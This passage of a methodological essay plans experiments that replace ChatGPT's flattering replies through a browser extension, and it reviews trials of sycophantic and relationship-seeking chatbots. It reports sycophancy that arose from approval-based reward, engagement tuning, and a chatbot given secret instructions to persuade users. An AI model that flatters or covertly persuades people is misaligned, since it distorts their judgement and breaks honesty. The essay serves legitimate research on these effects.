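A reply's delay and length can affect people independently of its content. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately awkward ones. One hid its reply behind a timer, and another answered in a single sentence. All six increased the effort people reported, the time they took and their sense that the writing was their own. These obstacles were harsher than a few seconds' wait, so the study doesn't measure how much a short delay matters. But it suggests that researchers should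 match delay and length across groups, especially since removing praise tends to shorten a reply.

### Page redesigns and browser rules

An extension finds a reply by looking for particular elements in the page's code. When the company redesigns the page, the extension may stop finding them without producing an error. The treatment group would then see ordinary replies, and the estimated effect would shrink. Researchers need a record of what appeared on the screen and an alert when the number of successful replacements drops.

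*Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) offers a partial solution for social media and messaging sites. When a page changes, a language model reads the new code and proposes where the extension should look. Software tests the proposal in a real browser, and a person approves it. The repair worked on all five archived versions of X that the researchers tried. A chatbot study would need the same kind of test for each website, including a check that no original text flashes up before it is replaced.

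Chrome's current extension rules, known as Manifest V3, stop most extensions from using the browser's network tools to hold and change traffic. An extension can still place a script in the chat page to intercept the page's own requests, as *Deglaze Me* does. The rules also bar extensions from downloading new code after installation, so a repair made during a trial normally has to pass the Chrome Web Store's review. *GPTFootprint* avoided the store by giving participants a ZIP file to install themselves, but every participant then has to install each repair by hand.

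### Phones, voice and agents

Phones are a bigger problem here than in the earlier browser experiments, because conversations carry over between devices. If Nadia uses her phone on the bus to ask about her sister, she gets the original replies, and these may influence what she reads at home. In the designs that use the researchers' server, ChatGPT never receives her laptop conversations, so they are missing from her phone. *GPTFootprint* told participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome for the week. This increases coverage but changes people's habits, and participants who tolerate the rule for a week may not follow it for a month.

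Replacing replies is harder still in voice conversations, even on a laptop. The extension would have to substitute new speech in the same voice, with a short enough delay that Nadia could still interrupt it. Editing the transcript afterwards would not change what she had already heard.

Some assistants also act outside the chat page, for example by sending emails or booking appointments. Suppose Nadia asks hers to write to her sister. The extension can soften the draft on the screen, but the assistant may send the original from the company's server, so her sister would receive a different message from the one Nadia approved. Researchers should therefore exclude any task in which the assistant can act on a participant's behalf, and the extension should never alter a request for permission.

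## What the comparison isolates and how many people it needs

Suppose Nadia rates how much her sister is to blame for their quarrel, from 0 to 10. After a month of ChatGPT's usual replies, she would answer 8. If software replaced the flattering replies with balanced ones during the same month, she would answer 6. Statisticians call these two answers her potential outcomes. The effect of the swap on her is 6 − 8 = −2, but nobody can observe it, because she lives through the month only once.

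Researchers therefore aim for an average. If *Y*(1) is a person's answer with the swap and *Y*(0) is the same person's answer without it, then

average effect = average of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] across everyone in the study

The swap can change individual people's answers without changing the average. If it lowered Nadia's answer by two points and raised Owen's by two, the average effect would be zero.

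### The effect of assignment

Researchers see *Y*(1) only in the swap group and *Y*(0) only in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups similar enough for each to show roughly what would have happened to the other. The difference between them is the intention-to-treat effect:

ITT = E[*Y* | *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0]

Here E means the average, and *A* is 1 for people assigned to the swap and 0 for people assigned to the control group.

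The calculation includes everyone in the group they were assigned to, even someone who removed the extension on the second day and hardly received the treatment. Leaving her out could bias the comparison, because she may have removed the extension because she disliked being contradicted, and the control group contains similar people who had no reason to leave. Researchers measure *adherence*, meaning how fully someone receives the assigned treatment, only after assignment, and *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* warns that using it carelessly in the analysis can spoil a fair comparison.

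The ITT effect is the effect of giving people this extension, but the question about Nadia is usually how the changed replies affect someone who reads them. The two effects are the same if everyone receives the full treatment, which is unlikely with a browser extension.

### When the software misses some of the replies

Suppose the extension fails completely for 20 of every 100 people in the swap group and works perfectly for the other 80. If the swap lowers blame by one point among those 80, the ITT effect is −0.8. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* gives the general formula:

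ITT = share of compliers × effect on compliers

Compliers are people who receive the treatment if assigned to it and don't receive it otherwise. Dividing −0.8 by 0.8 recovers the effect of −1 on them, under three assumptions:

- Assignment was random.
- Nobody would do the opposite of whatever they were assigned.
- Assignment affects people only through the treatment.

The last assumption is the difficult one to meet in a swap. If the extension also slows ChatGPT down or muddles its conversations, the estimated effect of removing flattery will include the resulting irritation. The result also applies only to the 80 people for whom the software worked. *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable*, a genetics paper that uses randomised trials as its model case, explains that estimating the average effect in everyone requires further assumptions, such as that the effect is the same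 for each person.

In a chatbot study, the more common problem is that the software reaches part of nearly everybody's use. Nadia might ask half of her questions on her laptop and half on her phone, so her coverage is 50%. Dividing the ITT effect by 0.5 then gives the effect of full coverage only if

effect at coverage *c* = *c* × effect at full coverage

This could be wrong in several ways. A few flattering replies on the phone may be enough to keep Nadia convinced, in which case removing half the flattery would achieve much less than half the full effect. She may save her most personal questions for her phone. She may also move more conversations there because the laptop version has become less pleasant, so the treatment itself would reduce coverage. Researchers should measure each person's coverage both before assignment and during the study.

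A chatbot's effects needn't be proportional to the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. Users' attachment was greatest at a moderate setting and lower at the strongest one, so scaling up the result from the moderate setting would have overestimated the effect of the strongest. The study varied the strength of a trait in every reply rather than the share of replies changed, but it is no safer to assume proportionality for that share.

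If the changed replies have no effect and the extension has no side effects, the true ITT effect is zero at any level of coverage. So the ITT comparison remains a fair test of whether there is any effect, even when its size is hard to interpret. Dividing the estimate by coverage doesn't make the test more sensitive, because it increases the margin of error by the same factor.

### How approval enters training

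Even with perfect coverage, it would be unclear what the swap had removed. Engagement tuning can enter an assistant in more than one way, and OpenAI described one of them in its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt. The company scores them with several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things it considers. In simplified form,

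total reward = (weight₁ × signal₁) + (weight₂ × signal₂) + …

OpenAI believes the update's new signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a balanced reply to Nadia scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on expected approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, the balanced reply wins. If approval gets 40% of the weight, the balanced reply scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours flattery even though the scores on the primary signal haven't changed.

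OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday the 27th it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update greatly changed how flattering the assistant was, but it makes a poor experiment because nearly everyone switched at about the same time, leaving no control group, and the faulty version lasted only a few days.

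Approval signals also shaped the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it trains its models. At best, comparing the two versions would show the effect of additional approval tuning.

Meta has tuned chatbots for engagement more openly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. The team also trained models on real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help choose replies for further training. In seven-day randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased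 engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

Those tests measured engagement rather than beliefs. They also didn't isolate the effect of engagement tuning, because the versions differed in other ways. For example, the share of instructions that the model followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project. A user may write more to a character because it flatters her or because it follows her instructions more often.

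Developers can also tune a chatbot without changing its model. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI optimises Ash, its mental health chatbot. The developers repeatedly rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions, test up to three new versions on users, and judge them mainly by whether people return the next day. They first reject any version that does worse on their safety or sycophancy tests. Because the model can stay the same, the company could undo this tuning by restoring an older set of instructions.

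### What else a substitute changes

Outsiders have none of these earlier versions. If they replace ChatGPT's replies with another model's, then, roughly,

difference in belief = effect of engagement tuning + effect of ability + effect of length + effect of tone + …

Suppose the less flattering substitute also gives shorter and less accurate advice, and after a month Nadia blames her sister less. The reduced flattery might have made her fairer to her sister, or she might have found the chatbot useless and phoned a friend instead.

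Isolating the effect of one feature is a general difficulty in experiments on text. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing one feature of a text while holding its other features fixed from the effect of assigning a text with a particular label. Random assignment identifies the second effect. If researchers label one set of replies "flattering" and another "balanced", and the flattering replies are also warmer and longer, the experiment measures the combined effect of all these differences.

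Statistical adjustment can help separate the effect of flattery from the effects of a reply's other features. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) found substantial bias in simple estimates because the same text carries both the feature under study and everything else. Correcting for this overlap reduced the error. But adjustment requires some flattering and some balanced replies of similar length and warmth, as well as measurements of the features that matter. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) provides ways to check how much omitted features could shift an estimate.

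In a month-long study, Nadia's reaction to the first week's replies influences what she asks in the second week, which affects how long and warm the next replies are. Adjusting for the length of later replies could therefore remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

### Five ways to narrow the comparison

Comparing a rewrite that removes flattery with a sham rewrite comes closest to changing one feature while keeping the rest the same. It estimates the effect of flattery, which may be more useful to know than the effect of engagement tuning as a whole. But tuning could also make a chatbot warmer, more talkative or more likely to end on a question. To work out how much harm tuning does through flattery alone, researchers would also need to know how much flattery it adds, which again requires versions of the assistant with and without the tuning.

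Using several substitute models helps keep the quirks of any one from explaining the result. If people blamed their sisters less with each of four substitutes, the poor spelling of one couldn't be the reason. But all four might share other differences from the real ChatGPT, such as having no access to its memory. Other companies may also have trained their models on user approval. A conclusion about models in general would still rest on a sample of four models, however many people take part.

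A graded-dose design keeps the model the same and varies the strength of a trait. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, then added or subtracted different amounts of it while the model was writing. This gave five versions, from cold to very friendly. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, it changed less with this method than with written instructions. Instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model at its strongest settings moved by less than a quarter of a point.

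On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, the versions used in the trial scored within 2% to 5% of the original model. But across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the friendliest. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness could therefore be an effect of sycophancy, even though the researchers changed only one number.

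A factorial design varies several features at once, in every combination. Kirk and colleagues crossed their five levels of friendliness with two kinds of topic and with memory on or off, which made 20 combinations of about 100 people each. The groups are less small than they sound, because each comparison uses everyone. To test memory, the researchers could compare all 999 people who had it with all 997 who didn't. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls the result an average marginal component effect. If researchers cross flattery with memory and make all the groups the same size, it is

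effect of flattery = ½ × [(effect with memory) + (effect without memory)]

OpenAI's experience is a good reason to test changes in combination, because each change in the faulty update had looked beneficial on its own. But in a two-by-two design, showing that memory changes the effect of flattery takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The cleanest remedy is for the company to supply two versions that share the same data, hidden instructions, memory and safety training, and differ only in whether training used signals of approval. If approval had 40% of the weight in the total reward, the company must still decide what to do with that 40% in the other version. Giving it all to correctness would produce a different assistant from sharing it among the remaining signals, so researchers should choose between these options before they see any results.

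Without OpenAI's help, researchers could train an open model twice, once with approval signals and once without, and use the extension to show each version to a different group. That would isolate the effect of engagement tuning in their own model. Whether the result applied to ChatGPT would depend on how closely they had imitated OpenAI's training, most of which is secret.

### A system that keeps learning

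The company's software continues to respond to a user after the researchers have changed the replies she sees. If Nadia gives a thumbs-up to a balanced replacement, the page may record it as approval of the flattering original, which she never saw. The extension should intercept the rating and keep it for the researchers.

Her own messages are harder to deal with. If balanced replies make her write more kindly about her sister, ChatGPT may store that change in its memory and answer differently on her phone, where the extension doesn't run. The ITT estimate correctly includes this effect of the swap, but the effect makes dividing by coverage even less reliable.

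A company may also train its next model on conversations from both groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem in A/B tests of recommendation systems. If people in the treatment group click more on recent posts, the control group's algorithm learns from those clicks and starts to favour recent posts too. Because each algorithm influences the other, the measured difference no longer shows what would happen if the company gave everyone the same algorithm. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this problem in a large field experiment. One remedy is to assign whole clusters of users to the same group. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes another, which weights each data point by how likely it is to have come from each group.

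Browser studies have an advantage here because they are so small that their participants' conversations would hardly affect a model trained on everyone's. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a study of 2,640 people would have included about one in 190,000 of them. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version in a test 10% of the traffic. At that scale, shared data could matter if a company retrained its models during the test.

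### Swapping the groups halfway

In a parallel design, one group gets the swap and the other doesn't. In a crossover design, everyone gets both conditions in random order, for example two weeks of balanced replies and two weeks of ordinary ones. Comparing each person's answers across the two periods removes most of the variation between people. If answers in the two periods have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover needs about 471 people to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. A parallel trial needs about 1,600 people to complete it, even after adjusting for a starting measurement with the same correlation.

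The saving depends on the first treatment wearing off before the second begins. Suppose balanced replies change Nadia's answer by an amount *t*, and an amount *k* remains after she returns to ordinary replies. The crossover estimate is then

*t* − *k*/2

If the whole change lasts, *k* equals *t* and the estimate is half the true effect. A gap between the two periods helps when effects fade, but a two-week break won't undo a lasting change, such as someone making up with her sister.

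A crossover trial suits clicks on search results, which rose again soon after Agarwal and Sen's extension removed the AI Overviews. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that beliefs may not change back, so a crossover is a poor choice for measuring them. Researchers who run one anyway can analyse the first period alone as an ordinary parallel trial, but it will have far fewer people than a parallel trial should have.

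Even a parallel design can miss the effects of flattery that participants read before the study began. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people who haven't used an assistant for personal advice, or by asking about subjects that participants have never discussed with one.

### Participants who affect each other

The notation *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) assumes that Nadia's answer depends only on her own assignment. This assumption fails if her sister is also in the study. A flattering chatbot might encourage the sister to send Nadia an angry message, and Nadia's opinion of her would get worse whatever Nadia's own chatbot said. Researchers can reduce this interference by recruiting one person from each household or assigning whole families to the same group.

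Some designs link participants who don't know each other. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds came from other participants' feeds, so one unusually nasty post could have reached many people.

An exchange between pairs creates a closer link. Nadia and Owen are as different from each other as Owen and Nadia are, so if the exchange is a big change for her, it's probably a big change for him. Their results will tend to be similar, and two similar results contain less information than two independent ones. Analysing the pair as two separate people makes the margin of error too small. The required sample grows by a factor of

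1 + correlation between partners' results

so a correlation of 0.2 means recruiting 20% more people. Researchers should assign each pair as a unit, to exchange or not, and include the pair in the analysis.

Lam and colleagues' statistical models accounted for repeated answers from the same person, but not for pairs. Their main result would be significant either way. The fall in interest was 8.73 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). Even if partners' changes had been identical, the ratio would still have been about 6.2, and about 2 is enough for significance. An effect on belief is likely to be much closer to that threshold.

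### How many people a study needs

Suppose the full treatment would change belief by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect chosen for this example. The researchers use a two-sided 5% test, so if the treatment did nothing they would have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an effect in one direction or the other. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups,

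people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.20, each group needs 393 people.

| Step | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | *d* = 0.20 | 393 |
| Partial coverage | The swap reaches half of each person's use and has half the effect, so *d* = 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Starting measurement | Correlation of 0.7 with the final answer | 801 |
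| Dropout | 61% stay to the end | 1,320 recruited |

Coverage matters most because it changes the effect size, *d*, which the formula squares, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Adjusting for each person's starting answer reduces the sample needed. If starting and final answers have a correlation of 0.7, starting answers account for 49% of the variation in final answers (0.7² = 0.49), so researchers need only 51% as many people. The retention rate comes from the advertising audit and is counted from the end of the set-up.

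A two-group study would therefore start with about 2,640 people. Only two-thirds of the people Lam and colleagues selected completed the set-up, and at that rate researchers would have to select nearly 4,000. A third group with untouched replies, to check the side effects of rewriting, would raise the starting number to 3,960.

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

recruits per group = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) ÷ (*c*² × *d*² × retention)

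where *r* is the correlation with the starting measurement, *c* is coverage and *d* is now the effect at full coverage. With 30% coverage instead of 50%, each group needs about 3,660 recruits. With 80% coverage, it needs about 515. It may be cheaper to recruit people who do most of their chatting on a computer than to recruit more people, although the result would then apply to an unusual kind of user.

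The other inputs are just as uncertain. If the correlation is 0.5, the number of recruits needed per group rises from 1,320 to about 1,940. Better retention would lower it. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who began their four-week trial, and at that rate the number would be 879. But those people used the researchers' own chatbot for a few minutes each weekday, while a browser study needs an extension to keep working on a commercial website for a month.

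The calculation also assumes that:

- Researchers assign people individually, and participants don't affect each other.
- Answers vary equally widely in both groups.
- The extension changes every reply it is supposed to change, and nobody in the control group receives the treatment some other way.
- Coverage is unrelated to how strongly a person responds.
- People who leave are similar to people who stay, in both groups.
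- There is one main outcome, and the researchers test it once, at the end.

The assumption about dropout may well fail, because some people will leave if their assistant becomes less agreeable. In the experiment on X, 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept the feed they had. Gauthier and colleagues checked that a gap of this size couldn't explain their results. A larger gap could bias the estimate, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove that bias.

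A pilot study can replace some of these guesses with measurements, but a small pilot can mislead. Piccardi and colleagues planned their sample using a pilot with 70 people. Judging by the final margin of error, the trial that reduced hostile posts would have needed about 2,350 people, rather than 727, to reach their target of 95% power to detect a two-point change.

The assumed effect of 0.20 could also be much too large. The ranking algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested for six months reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 21,500 people per group before any adjustment for starting answers or dropout.

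If the study finished with 801 people per group and found no difference, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.07. An effect of 0.10 on people who received half the treatment would then be unlikely. The interval for the full treatment would be twice as wide, assuming that half the coverage produces half the effect.

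## What trials lasting weeks have found about chatbots

The sample-size calculation assumed that a swap would change belief by 0.20 standard deviations. The best available check on that figure comes from trials in which researchers supplied or configured a chatbot, randomly varied the chatbot or people's conversations with it, and measured the results weeks later.

### Flattering and neutral advice

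The trial closest to Nadia's situation is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study of personal advice by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, 12 in all, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics in which a person has done, or is considering, something that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to matter in such situations, so the trial had a good chance of finding an effect.

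All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions on tone and format. The researchers instructed the sycophantic one to support the user's views. Models tend to agree with people even without being told to, so the neutral chatbot's replies were produced in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without any instruction about whether to agree, and a second call to a language model then removed any affirming language. For the challenging chatbot, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning.

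The second call is much like the rewrite an extension could perform on ChatGPT's replies, so the trial shows that this step can work in live conversations for three weeks. But the sycophantic replies didn't go through a sham rewrite, so if the extra call made the neutral replies slower, shorter or stiffer, the results also include the effects of those differences.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), although they spent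 about as much time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

Flattery had no significant effect on several other outcomes. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people (*d* = −0.08) and scored almost the same on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong (*d* = 0.01). They also rated themselves about equally favourably against the average person (*d* = 0.06).

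Only one of the four main outcomes changed, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. With about 340 people per group, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.04 to 0.34 for the preference and 0.05 to 0.35 for satisfaction, so the true effects could be much smaller than 0.20.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot compared too well with the people around them. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. In their statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Their explanation is plausible, but they randomised the chatbot rather than the feeling of being understood, so something else could have caused both changes.

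It is unclear whether flattery would make Nadia blame her sister more. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame or make people worse at seeing the other side. But they cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. The main results of the three-week trial do not include a measure of blame.

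### Liking a chatbot and missing it

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, British adults talked to one of the five versions of Llama, ranging from cold to strongly relationship-seeking, for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. They found both kinds about equally helpful.

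Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Those versions also raised how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points.

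These results matter for engagement tuning because companies often collect ratings after single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will like the chatbot later. A seven-day A/B test, like those Meta ran on its AI characters, could have the same problem.

The trial compared friendly versions with cold ones, though, and commercial chatbots fall between the two. On a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), the researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. Replacing its replies with plainer ones would be a smaller change than the one they tested, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

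The researchers also found that about 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. They estimated that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one would lead to one more person fitting this pattern. This estimate is less certain than the averages because it depends on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, and each person rated sadness only once a week.

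The two trials found different trends in how understood people felt over the weeks. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the feeling rose slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week across all versions. Kirk's team used a different measure, which combined feeling understood with feeling connected. Half of their participants debated UK policy with a chatbot that always argued for the proposal, which is unlikely to make anyone feel understood. Flattery may also keep its appeal longer than friendliness, but neither trial tested this.

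### Conversation topics and time spent

Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT that randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. These assignments support causal conclusions about the effects of voice and conversation type. The link between heavier use and loneliness does not have the same support, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT.

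Even the comparisons between assigned groups may be biased, because the analysis adjusts for daily time with the chatbot, which the assignment affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and expressive-voice users 6.16.

Suppose Nadia has the text version and chats for six minutes a day, so she is unusually keen for a text user and perhaps unusually lonely. Owen has the expressive voice and also chats for six minutes a day, as most people with that voice do. An analysis that compares people with equal chatting time will match Nadia with Owen and make the voice look better for loneliness than it is.

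After this adjustment, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points (about 0.05 standard deviations) less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones. Differences this small could easily come from the adjustment.

The trial had two other limitations. It had no group without a chatbot, so when loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, the researchers couldn't rule out causes such as holidays or the season. They also took the "initial" measures of emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so those scores already included any effect from that week.

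*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those assigned open-ended topics. It barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics, going from 20.2% to 19.0%. The share choosing a human fell by 10.3 points with personal topics and 1.5 points with non-personal ones.

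However, the groups were surprisingly different at the start. Dividing 981 people at random into three equal groups would produce initial preferences as far apart as 31.6%, 24.9% and 20.2% only about once in 300 attempts. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of people left each group. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the researchers excluded many for missing tasks or sending too few messages. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot dropped out of the personal-topic group, those left would have favoured AI from the beginning. Shi and colleagues adjust for the initial preference, but the people who stayed may also have been easier to persuade.

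The finding is still credible, because Kirk and colleagues found something similar in a trial that lost far fewer participants. There, people assigned emotional topics rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than people assigned political topics did.

### Loneliness and well-being

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the full results of the trial that compared an AI companion with word games. The companion was Replika, a commercial product that participants used through its ordinary app or website. The researchers asked both groups to take part for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days and checked time-stamped screenshots. Participants did their sessions on an average of 6.6 days a week.

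There was no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 155 people who finished. However, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two weeks, but not at the end.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). But in the group that played word games, participants who saw the games as more humanlike also reported that the games had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.33), so some people may just give high ratings to everything.

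A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of those in the sycophancy trial. Kirk and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on well-being. Users of the relationship-seeking and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A month of extra friendliness at that dose probably makes very little difference to either. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no effect of flattery on emotional well-being.

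What people discuss may matter slightly more. In Kirk's trial, people assigned emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned political ones. Some of this difference may reflect a benefit of discussing politics. After a month, the political group looked better off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the emotional group looked about the same as them. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

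In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Well-being was slightly lower after the advice than after the hobby chat, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

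Without the control group, individual cases of worsening depression or anxiety might also have looked like harm from AI advice. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of people in each group scored noticeably worse than before on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire. The rate was much the same in the control group, whose members had only talked about hobbies.

Chatbots designed to improve well-being may do better than general ones. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app called Flourish. Students with the app did better on some positive feelings, such as calm, but not on negative feelings, such as anxiety.

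### Acting on advice

Luettgau and colleagues also asked what people had done since the conversation. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it.

These figures suggest that one conversation can influence behaviour weeks later, but they don't show by how much. Participants reported their own behaviour, and "following advice" could range from trying a new recipe to leaving a job. Three in five people said they followed advice from a chat about hobbies, so even small changes probably counted. The trial also can't show whether people would follow bad advice, because software checked every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful.

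Access to personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Other trials also found small effects of personalisation. In Kirk's trial, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made it seem slightly more like a friend but did not affect well-being or how much people liked it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither.

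Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. The study randomised the comparison between the three chatbots but not the amount of use. Everyone had five sessions, so the estimated effect of repeated use comes from comparing people's earlier answers with their later ones. A few sessions or one questionnaire also provide a chatbot with much less information than the months of conversation that ChatGPT might have from Nadia.

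In a ten-day trial by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), participants worked through the same four career-planning activities either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. The chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans. This suggests that guided conversation can affect an important personal decision within days, though the effect could be good or bad depending on the plan.

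### Political and factual beliefs

Most experiments on AI and belief involve a single conversation, and some report very large effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, cite their earlier experiments, in which one conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Multiplying such figures by 30 would be a poor way to predict the effect of a month of daily conversations.

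For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot platform and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they randomly gave people either the ordinary chatbot or one with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The instructions were to do this only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy.

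Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the trial, some users of the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers conclude that persuasive conversations with chatbots are effective but rare in ordinary use.

Rarity is probably a large part of the explanation, but the two treatments differed in other ways. The secret arguments had to be subtle, and some of their effect may have faded before the final survey, whereas the open conversation took place during that survey. The trial also tested arguments against people's opinions, while a sycophantic chatbot would support those opinions.

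A more important difference is that Nadia raises the subject herself most evenings, which gives her chatbot many chances to change her mind. A chatbot has few chances to change anyone's mind about basic income if that topic rarely comes up. A swap study is therefore more likely to find an effect on a subject that participants already discuss often than on one the researchers choose.

Kirk's trial measured one other belief, whether AI is really conscious. After a month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to think it is, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also collected data on moral judgements and donations to charity, but left those results for another paper.

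### Comparing the effects

| Trial | Randomised comparison | Dose | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
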